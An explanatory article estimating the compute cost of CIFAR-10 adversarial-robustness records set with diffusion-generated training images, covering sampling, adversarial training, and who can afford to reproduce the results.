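# The cost of setting adversarial robustness records with generated images, and who can reproduce them

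## What is a record-setting recipe with generated images, and what has to be paid for?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed by a small, bounded amount so that the classifier gets it wrong. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice, so the network may output "deer" for a picture that still looks like a horse. Researchers have known about this weakness since 2013 and have put much work into training networks that resist it.

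Much of that work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes (airplanes, cats, trucks and so on), with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. In the standard version of the problem an attacker may change all 3,072 numbers at once, but none of them by more than 8. Researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and write the limit as

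$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le 8/255,$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the altered one, and the left-hand side is the largest change to any single number.

The limit is so tight because the right answer should stay the same, and mostly it does. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) took the 2,629 test images on which an attack had fooled their best network and showed the altered versions to three members of their own team and to GPT-4. They concluded that 727 of the images no longer showed a recognizable member of the labelled class. Three in-house raters are a small sample, but probably nobody could score perfectly, and the team estimated average human performance on such images at about 90%.

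A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, and this is the number people compete over.

### Training on attacked images

The defence behind the records is adversarial training. At every training step, a program attacks the network as it currently stands and then trains it to give the right answers on the attacked images. For a network $f$ with weights $\theta$, and a loss $L$ that is large when the network is wrong, the problem is

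$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) \Big],$$

with $y$ the correct label and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the training images. The inner maximum is the worst altered image within the limit. The outer minimum is ordinary training.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network with millions of weights, so the recipes approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the limit. In each step, it computes whether raising or lowering each of the 3,072 numbers would increase the loss, moves every number by a fixed amount in that direction, and pulls back any that went over the limit. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used ten steps of 2/255 for every training image, and several later groups adopted its recipe. Four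 steps are enough to move a pixel from its original value to the limit, and the other six are used to search for a combination of changes that increases the loss further.

The record recipes use a version of the loss called TRADES:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(x')\big) \Big].$$

CE, the cross-entropy, is the ordinary classification loss on the unaltered image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, so this term penalises a network whose predictions change when the image does. The constant $\beta$ sets how much stability under attack counts relative to accuracy on clean images. Wang and colleagues set it to 5 on CIFAR-10, and Bartoldson and colleagues kept that value.

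Robust classifiers are less accurate on unaltered images than ordinarily trained ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a related design and found an average difference of 7.6 percentage points. More than half of the comparisons used a related design, but those using the same design gave almost the same average.

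The networks are mostly wide residual networks. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes very deep networks trainable. The wide kind has more channels in each layer. WRN-28-10, which is 28 layers deep and 10 times the base width, has 36 million parameters, and WRN-70-16 has 267 million, both large for images this small.

### Keeping score

Robust accuracy depends on the attack. A weak attack makes any network look good, so researchers have settled on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and count an image as correct only if the network withstands all of them. Two are self-adjusting versions of PGD. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and the fourth, Square, uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reports how its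 best network's accuracy changed as each attack was added. It was 68.46% after one version of PGD, 66.13% after both and 66.11% after FAB, and Square did not lower it further.

RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on these scores. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) described evaluations of more than 120 models and a library with the weights of more than 80. They also invited outsiders to submit attacks tailored to specific defences, because AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bunzel counted 98 entries dated 2018 to 2024, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.4%.

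The leaderboard does not accept defences that rely on randomness or on an optimisation loop at test time, because tailored attacks often break them. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) point out in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that this leaves adversarial training as the way to compete. Nearly all the cost therefore comes before the finished classifier is tested.

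### Why extra images help

Adversarial training overfits badly on 50,000 images. When Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 passes over CIFAR-10 alone, its robust accuracy on the test set was 54.37% around pass 91 but fell to 45.29% by the end, even though it was still improving on the training images. With one million generated images added, the same network finished at 63.50%, without the late drop.

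Researchers already expected more data to help. Before they used generated images, the best network reached 57.14% with CIFAR-10 alone and 65.87% with additional photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection since withdrawn because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal and colleagues asked whether a generator trained only on the original 50,000 images could close the gap.

The generator has seen no new photographs, but the team's explanation is that extra images help if they are varied and are not near-copies of the training set. To check, they took 10,000 images of each kind and found each one's closest match among equal-sized samples of training images, test images and other images of the same kind. For mixup, a common technique that blends training images, 90% of the closest matches were training images and 4% were test images. For images from a diffusion model, the shares were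 29% and 29%, so the generated images lay as close to photographs the generator had never seen as to those it had learned from. The comparison uses a rough measure of similarity, as the team admitted, but it fits the training results. Even blurry blobs, drawn from a bell curve fitted to each class, added 0.93 points.

### The three stages of the recipe

The recipe begins with a generator trained only on the original data. Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps until a picture is left. Gowal and colleagues downloaded a pretrained DDPM, a diffusion model from 2020. Wang and colleagues downloaded EDM, a 2022 model whose images are closer to real ones by the usual measure, FID, on which lower is better. On CIFAR-10, DDPM scores a little over 3 and EDM scores 1.82. Bartoldson and colleagues used EDM and two other generators, PFGM++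 and DG, which score 1.76 and 1.65.

The next component is the generated pool, the stored set of synthetic images from which training batches are drawn. Each image needs a label. The 2021 DDPM generated images without a specified class, so an ordinary classifier with 95.68% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set had to label them afterwards. The EDM model takes the class as an input, so its images don't need to be labeled afterwards. For their one-million-image pools, Wang and colleagues generated five million images and kept the fifth that an ordinary classifier scored highest. For larger pools, they kept every image they generated.

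The last stage is adversarial training of a new classifier on batches that mix original and generated images in a fixed proportion. Each generated image goes through the same ten PGD steps as an original one, so training on it takes just as much compute.

### What counts as an epoch

An epoch here means 50,000 images shown to the network, the size of the original CIFAR-10 training set, regardless of how many generated images are in the pool. In most of machine learning, an epoch is one pass through the training data, so its length grows in proportion to the dataset.

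For pools of more than one million generated images, Wang and colleagues used an "original-to-generated ratio" of 0.2. The name is slightly misleading, because the number is the share of original images in each batch. At this setting, one epoch consists of 10,000 real images and 40,000 generated ones. Replacing a pool of 5 million with one of 50 million changes which generated images are used but does not change the epoch's length.

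Some arithmetic shows what this does over a full run of 2,000 epochs. These are estimates derived from the published settings:

- Images shown in total: 2,000 × 50,000 = 100 million.
- Real images: 2,000 × 10,000 = 20 million, so each of the 50,000 originals appears about 400 times.
- Generated images: 2,000 × 40,000 = 80 million, so each image in a pool of 50 million appears 1.6 times on average.

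The cost of sampling and storage therefore depends on the size of the pool, and the cost of training depends on the number of epochs. Either number can be raised without changing the other. The 2021 run used a pool of 100 million images and trained for 2,000 epochs, so if its batches included any real images, part of the pool can never have been used in training.

Bartoldson and colleagues gave the length of their largest run in images instead of epochs. The network saw 500 million images, counting repeats, drawn from CIFAR-10 and about 300 million distinct synthetic images, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the run was equivalent to 10,000 epochs.

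### The records

The table lists the main CIFAR-10 records set with generated images, all at 8/255 and under AutoAttack. It is a history, not a current leaderboard. Batch size is the number of images the network processes for each weight update.

| Year | Record | Generator | Generated pool | Network | Epochs | Batch size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | DDPM | 100 million | WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | 1,024 | 66.11% |
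| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | EDM | 50 million | WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | 1,024 | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | EDM, PFGM++, DG | about 300 million | WRN-94-16 | about 10,000 (estimate) | 2,048 | 73.71% |

The 2021 and 2023 runs are unusually easy to compare because they used the same network, number of epochs and batch size. The 2023 run had an image pool half as large, yet its robust accuracy was 4.6 points higher, most likely because the images were better and their labels more reliable. The 2024 run changed nearly everything at once, including showing the network five times as many images, and gained another 3.0 points.

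Later work has kept to the same recipe. Huang and colleagues listed three results with 50 million generated images and 2,000 epochs: 71.07% for a modified WRN-70-16, 71.31% for a vision transformer (a different type of network), and 72.03% for their own version of that transformer, which also learns from the diffusion model's internal activations. All three fall short of the 2024 figure. Bunzel gives one higher number, 75.28%, for a WRN-94-16 with a method called MeanSparse. MeanSparse modifies an already trained network, so it does not belong in a history of training runs. Such modifications are also a natural target for the tailored attacks that RobustBench invites.

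### What has to be paid for

Generator training is the easiest cost to overlook. For CIFAR-10, both Gowal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues avoided it by using weights that other people had trained and put online. For CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, both groups trained their own generators and bore the cost themselves.

The next expense is sampling the images. Each image takes a series of denoising steps, 20 for EDM, and generating five million images took about 11 hours on four Nvidia A100 graphics processors. The images must then be stored on disk, at 3,072 bytes each before compression.

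Classifier training uses the ten PGD steps. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that these and the TRADES loss make each training step take about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

The hyperparameter search also has to be paid for. It consists of trial runs to choose the batch size, the learning rate, the mixing ratio and $\beta$. Papers rarely report these runs next to the headline result. Gowal and colleagues trained two networks for every setting they tried and kept the one that did better on held-out images, which doubled the cost of each setting.

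The final item to pay for is evaluation, which includes running AutoAttack on 10,000 test images. Wang and colleagues also attacked 1,024 held-out images with 40 PGD steps during every epoch to pick the best version of the network.

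## What does it cost to sample tens of millions of images?

Every denoising step of a diffusion model needs at least one run of its neural network, called a pass. Passes take up nearly all the computing time, so the cost of a generated pool is a simple product:

$$\text{cost} = \text{images} \times \text{passes per image} \times \text{cost of one pass}.$$

The images don't depend on each other, so several machines can sample them at once. Four processors take a quarter of the time one would, for the same total processor-hours.

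### From 1,000 passes to 39

DDPM (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020, *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*) turns noise into an image in 1,000 steps. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current image, and the program subtracts a small part of that noise and adds a little fresh noise. Each step takes one pass through the network, so each image takes 1,000 passes. Ho and colleagues chose 1,000 steps to match the number of passes in earlier work and did not try other numbers.

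EDM needs far fewer passes. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, treated sampling as following a curve from pure noise down to a clean picture:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{x - D(x;t)}{t}.$$

Here $x$ is the current image, $t$ is its noise level and $D(x;t)$ is the network's estimate of the clean image. The formula gives the direction of the curve at any point, and computing that direction takes one pass through the network.

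Euler's method is the simplest way to follow the curve. It moves in a straight line to the next noise level, using the direction at the current point. Because the curve bends, each step lands slightly off it. EDM uses Heun's method, which takes a trial Euler step, runs the network again at the landing point, then redoes the step from the starting point with the average of the two directions. Halving the step size divides the error of one Euler step by about four and that of one Heun step by about eight, so Heun's method can take longer steps for the same accuracy.

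Each Heun step takes two passes except the last, which takes one because the noise level reaches zero and a second calculation would divide by zero. A run of $N$ steps therefore takes $2N-1$ passes. Karras and colleagues used 18 steps for CIFAR-10, or 35 passes. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), a theoretical paper on how diffusion models produce new images, uses the same sampler and gives the same count. Wang and colleagues' recipe uses 20 steps, or 39 passes, about 26 times fewer than DDPM's 1,000.

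The saving in computing time is smaller than that, because each EDM pass takes more computation. Karras and colleagues doubled the number of channels in the layers at the full 32 by 32 resolution. The arithmetic in a convolutional layer grows with its input channels times its output channels, so those layers need about four times as much arithmetic.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on the whole network. With 20 Heun steps, an older network with the narrower layers produced five million images in 3.62 hours. The comparable version of EDM took 10.81 hours, presumably on the same hardware, so an EDM pass takes about three times as long. But EDM lowered FID from 2.98 to 1.96, and classifiers trained on its images gained about one point of robust accuracy.

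### The price of an EDM pool

Wang's team generated its images with the version of EDM that takes the class as an input, which is about 1% slower. The cost follows from its published timing:

- Five million images: 10.92 hours × 4 A100s = 43.7 A100-hours.
- One million images: 43.7 ÷ 5 = 8.7 A100-hours.
- Fifty million images: 8.74 × 50 = 437 A100-hours (estimate).

Each A100 produces about 32 images per second, and the four together would need four and a half days for the full pool.

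Wang and colleagues also timed the sampler at other settings and trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs on one million images from each setting. The table shows their timings scaled up to 50 million images.

| Steps | Passes per image | A100-hours for 50 million images (estimate) | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 104 | 35.54 | 57.78% |
| 10 | 19 | 215 | 2.48 | 62.81% |
| 15 | 29 | 325 | 1.85 | 63.24% |
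| 20 | 39 | 437 | 1.82 | 63.35% |
| 30 | 59 | 659 | 1.86 | 63.25% |
| 40 | 79 | 881 | 1.88 | 63.03% |

The cost per pass barely changes from row to row, which confirms that the number of passes determines the total cost. Going beyond 20 steps costs more and makes both the images and the classifier slightly worse.

Sampling with 15 steps instead of 20 would have saved about 112 A100-hours on the large pool. Robust accuracy differs by 0.11 points between the two, which is too little to distinguish from chance, because it varied with a standard deviation of 0.12 points when the team trained the 20-step classifier five times. Ten steps would have halved the sampling compute but lowered robust accuracy by about half a point, which is too much to attribute to chance.

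Image quality drops sharply somewhere below ten sampling steps. Bartoldson and colleagues measured an FID of 6.79 at seven steps and 14.26 at six. Even so, a classifier trained with five-step images did better than one trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

These results may not fully carry over to the large pool. The team normally filtered its one-million-image pools but not its larger ones. If it filtered the pool here, the filter removed many of the bad images that a sampler with few steps produces, and the same cut in steps could do more harm with an unfiltered pool.

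The 2024 record's pool of roughly 300 million images came from three generators: EDM (20 steps), PFGM++ (18 steps) and DG (20 steps). If each supplied a third of the images and all three took the same time per pass, the same arithmetic gives a total of about 2,500 A100-hours. The true figure is probably higher, because DG runs a second network to correct the first.

Bartoldson and colleagues also deliberately generated worse images to measure how image quality affects robustness. They made 490 million images in total, which took about 3,100 A100-hours by the same estimate.

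### The 2021 pool of 100 million

Gowal and colleagues do not say how long their 100 million DDPM images took to generate. They downloaded the generator, however, and Ho and colleagues had published its speed. A batch of 256 images took 17 seconds on a TPU v3-8, a Google machine that they called similar to eight Nvidia V100 graphics processors. At that speed:

- 100 million ÷ 256 = 390,625 batches.
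- 390,625 × 17 seconds = 6.6 million seconds, or about 1,845 hours on one machine.
- 1,845 × 8 = about 14,800 V100-hours.

That is 77 days on a single TPU v3-8. Sampling would have taken 19 days on the hardware the team used to train its classifiers, which had four times as many TPU cores.

The V100 is older and slower than the A100, so this total cannot be compared directly with the 437 hours above. The older network's timing can be used to estimate the total in A100-hours. That network took 14.5 A100-hours to make five million images at 39 passes each. Making 100 million images at 1,000 passes each takes 513 times as many passes, or about 7,400 A100-hours at the same speed. This estimate is probably too high, and half of it would be plausible, because the older network has four blocks of layers at each resolution and the original DDPM has only two.

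The number of passes is a larger uncertainty. Gowal's team does not state its sampler settings, so the 1,000 passes are an assumption, and faster methods already existed. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) showed that a network trained the same way as DDPM could produce good images 10 to 50 times faster by taking larger steps. That would cut 7,400 A100-hours to roughly 150 to 740. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) reports near-optimal FID with only 100 steps, though for models with a modified training loss.

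The quality of the images suggests that Gowal and colleagues used the slow method. They measured an FID of 3.15 for their DDPM images, close to the 3.17 that Ho and colleagues had reported with all 1,000 steps. Using far fewer steps would probably have worsened the FID. Wang and colleagues got 10.06 when they ran the older network with Euler's method for about 40 steps. Gowal and colleagues could still have used a few hundred steps, so sampling could have taken anywhere from several hundred to several thousand A100-hours, more likely in the upper part of that range.

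If the full sampler was used, the 2021 pool cost up to 17 times as much to generate as the 2023 pool. It had twice as many images, but the classifier trained on it was weaker.

### When no trained generator exists

The figures so far leave out training the generator, which a group working with a new dataset has to do itself. Karras and colleagues trained each of their CIFAR-10 generators in about two days on eight V100s, or roughly 384 V100-hours. DDPM took 10.6 hours on the TPU v3-8, or about 85 V100-hours by the same rough equivalence. Because DDPM takes less compute to train but more to sample from, EDM needs less compute overall only when the pool is large. For pools of tens of millions of images, the compute EDM saves in sampling is many times the extra it needs for training.

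Wang and colleagues give no training times for their CIFAR-100 and SVHN generators (SVHN is a set of house-number photographs), but the standard schedule would have taken about 384 V100-hours for each. Both generators gave their best FID at 25 sampling steps rather than 20, which raises the compute needed for 50 million images from 437 to about 549 A100-hours.

TinyImageNet has larger images, at 64 by 64 pixels, and its 200 classes all appear in the much larger ImageNet. Wang's team first trained a generator on TinyImageNet alone, and a classifier trained with its images reached 23.40% robust accuracy. The same classifier design reached 31.30% when the team instead downloaded a generator that Karras and colleagues had trained on ImageNet.

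Producing the downloaded file took two weeks on 32 graphics processors of the A100's generation, or about 10,750 processor-hours. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing power, because the ImageNet generator was also trained on many more photographs. It does show how much of the computation can go into making a file that someone else has put online.

### Keeping one image in five

Filtering multiplies the compute needed for each image kept. Wang and colleagues kept one image in five, so a million filtered images took 43.7 A100-hours instead of 8.7. Scoring the candidates added only one pass of an ordinary classifier per image, compared with the 39 passes needed to generate it.

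Skipping the filter would have given a better result for the same money. In the team's comparison of pool sizes, the classifier trained with the best one million images finished at 63.50% robust accuracy, and the one trained with five million unfiltered images finished at 64.05%. Sampling cost the same in both cases, and so did training, since both runs lasted 400 epochs. The filter saved only disk space, reducing storage from about 15 gigabytes to 3.

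Gowal and colleagues kept the best fifth of the images from two weaker generators, BigGAN and VDVAE, but did not filter the DDPM images by score. They sampled from DDPM until every class had enough images.

### Storage and unused images

At 3,072 bytes per image, a pool of 50 million takes up 154 gigabytes uncompressed, which fits on an ordinary disk. Gowal and colleagues considered generating images during training but made them in advance for efficiency. A group that stores its pool can reuse it for every trial run and the final one, so it pays for sampling once per pool, however many classifiers it trains.

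Not every stored image necessarily gets used. The 2023 record run drew 80 million times from its pool of 50 million. If the training program picks each image at random from the whole pool, some images come up several times and others never do. The chance that a particular image is never picked is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{50{,}000{,}000}\right)^{80{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1.6} \approx 0.20.$$

About ten million images would then have gone unused, and generating them would have taken 88 A100-hours. This assumes the program draws with replacement, so it can pick the same image twice in a row. A program that shuffles the pool and goes through it in order would use every image at least once. The table shows the results of the same formula for all three record pools.

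| Pool | Disk space | Generated images shown in training | Share never used, if drawn with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 100 million | 307 GB | at most 100 million | 37% or more |
| Wang and colleagues, 50 million | 154 GB | 80 million | 20% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, about 300 million | 922 GB | about 438 million | 23% |

Short training runs leave far more images unused, whatever order they are drawn in. Wang and colleagues compared pool sizes using 400 epochs of training with 70% generated images in each batch, so each network was trained on only 14 million generated images. With the largest pool, of 50 million, at least 36 million images were never used.

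Robust accuracy was 64.28% with a pool of ten million images and 64.51% with 50 million, but the network given 50 million could have seen at most 14 million distinct images during its short training run. The experiment shows that a larger pool adds little in a short run. It doesn't test whether one would help in a longer run.

### Faster generators

Newer samplers can reduce the number of passes without retraining. Multistep methods reuse the results of earlier passes, which Heun's method discards after each step, so they get a similar gain in accuracy from one pass per step. *RBF-Solver* (2026) tests several of them on an older CIFAR-10 network. Its best version reaches an FID of 4.26 with 10 passes, 2.87 with 15 and 2.60 with 20, and doubling the passes to 40 only lowers it to 2.48.

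If 20 passes were also enough for EDM's network, sampling 50 million images would take about 224 A100-hours, roughly half of what Wang and colleagues needed. The paper does report the same pattern among the solvers on EDM. But a slightly worse FID can matter here, as the ten-step result above showed, and the only real test is to train a robust classifier on images sampled in 20 passes.

Other generators learn from the start to take very large steps. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) describes one that makes a CIFAR-10 image in four steps, trained with a second network that judges its output. Distillation trains a new network to reproduce a slow sampler's results in one or a few passes. If each pass takes as long as one of EDM's, 50 million images would take about 45 A100-hours at four passes per image and 11 at one.

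Someone has to train the fast generator first, and the two-day EDM run suggests roughly how long that takes. For a single pool of 50 million images, this training could use up most of the saving from faster sampling. More of the saving would remain for a pool of 300 million, or if many groups downloaded the same generator. Either way, the saving applies to the smaller part of the 2023 total, because adversarial training of the classifier cost several times as much as sampling its images.

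## Why does adversarially training a large network cost so much?

Sampling a pool of 50 million images takes about 437 A100-hours. Training the 2023 record classifier on that pool took about 2,650. The cost is again a product:

$$\text{cost} = \text{image presentations} \times \text{passes per presentation} \times \text{cost of one pass}.$$

An image presentation is one image shown to the network once. The 2023 record took 100 million of them. All three factors are large in a record run.

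### Twenty-seven passes instead of three

A forward pass runs an image through the network to get a prediction. A backward pass then works back from the loss to find how each weight should change. It takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, because at every layer it computes both how the loss depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's input. An ordinary training step therefore takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes.

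Bartoldson and colleagues ran an operation counter on their adversarial training program and got 27 forward passes' worth of arithmetic per image. They break the number down like this:

- **Ten PGD steps, 20 passes.** Each step needs a forward pass and a backward pass. The attack changes the image and leaves the weights alone, so the backward pass computes only half of what it usually does and costs one forward pass instead of two.
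- **Clean predictions for the attack, 1 pass.** The attack tries to push the network's predictions away from those it makes on the unaltered image, so the program has to compute those once.
- **The TRADES loss, 2 passes.** The loss compares the predictions on the unaltered image and the attacked one.
- **The final backward pass, 4 passes.** It costs the usual two, doubled because the loss depends on two versions of the image.

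An adversarial training step takes 27 passes and an ordinary one takes three, which gives the factor of nine. The program computes the clean predictions twice, so one pass could be removed, but that would save less than 4%. If the program also computed the weight gradients during the attack, where they aren't used, each PGD step would take three passes and the whole training step would take 37.

The PGD steps take up 20 of the 27 passes, so about three quarters of the arithmetic goes into making attacked images that the program uses once and discards. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 robust networks at DeepMind for *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* and settled on ten steps. Fewer steps would reduce the computation, but they warn that with fewer than seven, the network often learns to make its gradients useless to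 the attacker instead of becoming robust, and a stronger attack still fools it. More than ten steps brought no significant improvement. Faster methods exist, and *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports cutting training time roughly in half on a small network.

### Checking the count against a clock

In one set of timings, adversarial training took less than seven times as long as ordinary training, although it needs nine times the arithmetic. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) timed both kinds of training for 155 epochs on two V100s. A WRN-28-10 took 2.2 hours with ordinary training and 14.7 hours with adversarial training, a factor of 6.7. For a ResNet-50, another residual network, the factor was 6.2.

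The measurements were made with an older loss that trains on the attacked image alone. It needs 20 passes for the attack and three for the training step, compared with three in total for ordinary training, so it should take 7.7 times as long. The measured factors are somewhat lower, probably because loading the images and updating the weights takes equally long in both kinds of training. If the factor for TRADES is lower than its pass count predicts by the same proportion, TRADES takes about eight times as long as ordinary training.

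*Ignition Phase* (2025) measured a similar ratio. An adversarial epoch took 123.85 seconds and an ordinary one took 19.25, a factor of 6.4. But the paper says the attack used 20 steps, which should have made the factor about 14. Ten steps would fit the timings much better, so the 20 may be an error.

### The arithmetic of a record

The cost of a single pass depends on the network. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, give 10.5 billion operations per forward pass for WRN-28-10 and 77.6 billion for WRN-70-16. For the 2023 record this gives:

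- One image presentation: 27 × 77.6 billion = 2.1 trillion operations.
- 100 million presentations: about 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations (estimate).

Bartoldson and colleagues needed a shortcut for this sum when they fitted their scaling laws, and arrived at

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,N D,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of image presentations. Its error never exceeded 1% across 233 combinations of network and dataset. With 267 million weights and 100 million presentations it also gives 2.1 × 10²⁰.

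The constant looks arbitrary, but it can be rebuilt from the design of the network. Dividing it by 27 leaves about 290 operations per weight in each forward pass. A convolutional layer slides the same weights across the whole picture and uses each of them once at every position, with one multiplication and one addition. A wide residual network has three groups of layers, which work on grids of 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 positions. The number of channels doubles from each group to the next, so the layers have four times as many weights. On average, then, a weight does its work at

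$$\frac{1 \times 1024 + 4 \times 256 + 16 \times 64}{1 + 4 + 16} \approx 146$$

positions. Two operations at each makes 293, close to the measured 290.

This is why a network with only 267 million weights can be so expensive to train. The corresponding rule for language models is $6ND$, where $D$ is the number of tokens (word fragments), because a language model uses each weight about once per token and ordinary training takes three passes. Per weight, training a robust classifier on one tiny picture takes about 1,300 times as much computation as training a language model on one token.

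Setting the 2023 record took an estimated 860 times as much arithmetic as the ordinary WRN-28-10 run that Gupta and colleagues completed in 2.2 hours. It required nine times as many passes per image, 7.4 times as much work in each pass, and 12.9 times as many images. None of these increases alone would have made the run unaffordable for a university group.

The 2024 record used a network with 366 million weights and 500 million presentations, for which the formula gives 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, nearly seven times the 2023 figure.

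### Days and A100-hours

Wang and colleagues published the average time per epoch for both of their networks, so the length of their runs follows directly:

- WRN-70-16 on eight A100s: 9.93 minutes × 2,000 epochs = 331 hours, or 13.8 days. Times eight, that is about 2,650 A100-hours.
- WRN-28-10 on four A100s: 3.45 minutes × 1,600 epochs = 92 hours, or 3.8 days. Times four, that is about 370 A100-hours.

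Both networks trained on a pool of 50 million images. The small one reached 67.17% robust accuracy and the large one 70.69%. The additional 3.5 points cost about seven times as much as training the small network.

Bartoldson and colleagues report the compute for their record-setting run in operations rather than hours. If their program ran as fast per processor as Wang's, the run would have taken an estimated 18,000 A100-hours.

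A better-tuned program could probably have finished Wang's large run in considerably less time. The run works out at about 22 trillion operations per second on each A100, which is 14% of the 156 trillion Nvidia rates the chip for in TF32. The team used PyTorch, which normally chooses this reduced-precision format for convolutions on the A100. No real program reaches the rated maximum, but 14% is low.

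### The same job on other machines

Three teams have published timings for what seems to be nearly the same job, 400 epochs of WRN-70-16 with TRADES and ten attack steps. The speeds in the last column are estimates based on an assumed 27 passes.

| Team | Hardware | Time | Operations per second, per processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | 32 TPU v3 cores | 6 hours | 61 trillion |
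| Wang and colleagues | 8 A100s | 66 hours (estimate) | 22 trillion |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | 4 V100s | over 16 days | under 8 trillion |

Debenedetti and colleagues call the network in the bottom row "WideResNet-76-10", which is not one of the four networks they tested. They probably meant WideResNet-70-16. A WideResNet-76-10 would need less than half as much arithmetic, so the V100s would look even slower.

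The top row is harder to accept. Google rates a TPU v3 chip at 123 trillion operations per second, and each chip has two cores, so 61 trillion per core is essentially the theoretical maximum. Gowal and colleagues also report 2.5 hours for WRN-28-10 on the same machine. At the speed that implies, the large network would have needed about 18 hours. Six hours for the full job is barely credible, though some of the difference may be real because wide layers use a TPU more efficiently than narrow ones.

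Even 18 hours would be less than a third of the time it takes on eight A100s and about a twentieth of the time on four V100s. A full 2,000 epochs would take between 30 hours and four days on the DeepMind machine, and more than 80 days on the four V100s. A group with four V100s could in principle run the recipe once, but if it found a mistake in the settings, it would not have time to run the recipe again before the next conference deadline.

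### Why 2,000 epochs

Without generated images, long training makes the network overfit. When Wang and colleagues added a pool of 20 million generated images, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 kept rising with longer training, as the table shows. Every row is a separate run with a batch size of 2,048, and the A100-hours are estimates based on the team's time per epoch.

| Epochs | A100-hours | Final robust accuracy | Gain over the row above |
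|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 92 | 63.84% | |
| 800 | 184 | 65.63% | 1.79 |
| 1,200 | 276 | 66.60% | 0.97 |
| 1,600 | 368 | 67.10% | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 460 | 67.17% | 0.07 |
| 2,400 | 552 | 67.30% | 0.13 |

Most of the benefit comes by epoch 1,600. The last 800 epochs took 184 A100-hours and added 0.20 points, not much more than the 0.12-point standard deviation between repeated runs.

A larger network may benefit more from extra epochs. WRN-70-16 went from 67.92% with 800 epochs to 70.69% with 2,000, almost twice the small network's gain from the same increase. But the pool also grew from 5 million images to 50 million and the batch size doubled, so the comparison is only suggestive.

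Finding the right training length also takes a lot of compute. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, falls gradually and reaches its lowest point at the end of the run. A 2,400-epoch run stopped at epoch 1,200 therefore can't replace a 1,200-epoch run, and each length needs a separate run. The six runs in the table add up to about 1,930 A100-hours, nearly three quarters of the compute used for the record itself.

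### Why large batches

A larger batch reduces the number of weight updates that must happen one after another in each epoch, but the amount of arithmetic stays the same.

| Run | Epochs | Batch size | Image presentations | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2020, no added images | 200 | 128 | 10 million | 78,000 |
| DeepMind, early 2021, added images | 800 | 1,024 | 40 million | 39,000 |
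| 2021 and 2023 records | 2,000 | 1,024 | 100 million | 98,000 |
| 2024 record | about 10,000 | 2,048 | 500 million | 244,000 |

The top row gives the default settings from Gowal and colleagues' 2020 study, and the settings below it come from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021). Between 2020 and 2023, the number of images grew tenfold while the number of updates grew by a quarter. Updates must run one after another, but the images within a batch can be spread over many processors, so larger batches let teams with more hardware train on many more images without waiting ten times as long.

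Larger batches also keep the hardware busier, up to a point. On 32 TPU cores, each epoch in the 2020 study took 27 seconds with a batch of 128, which leaves each core only four images at a time, and 18 seconds with a batch of 1,024. The gain seems to disappear beyond a few hundred images. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports 2.5 hours for 400 epochs of WRN-28-10 with a batch of 512, and the 2021 record team needed the same time with 1,024.

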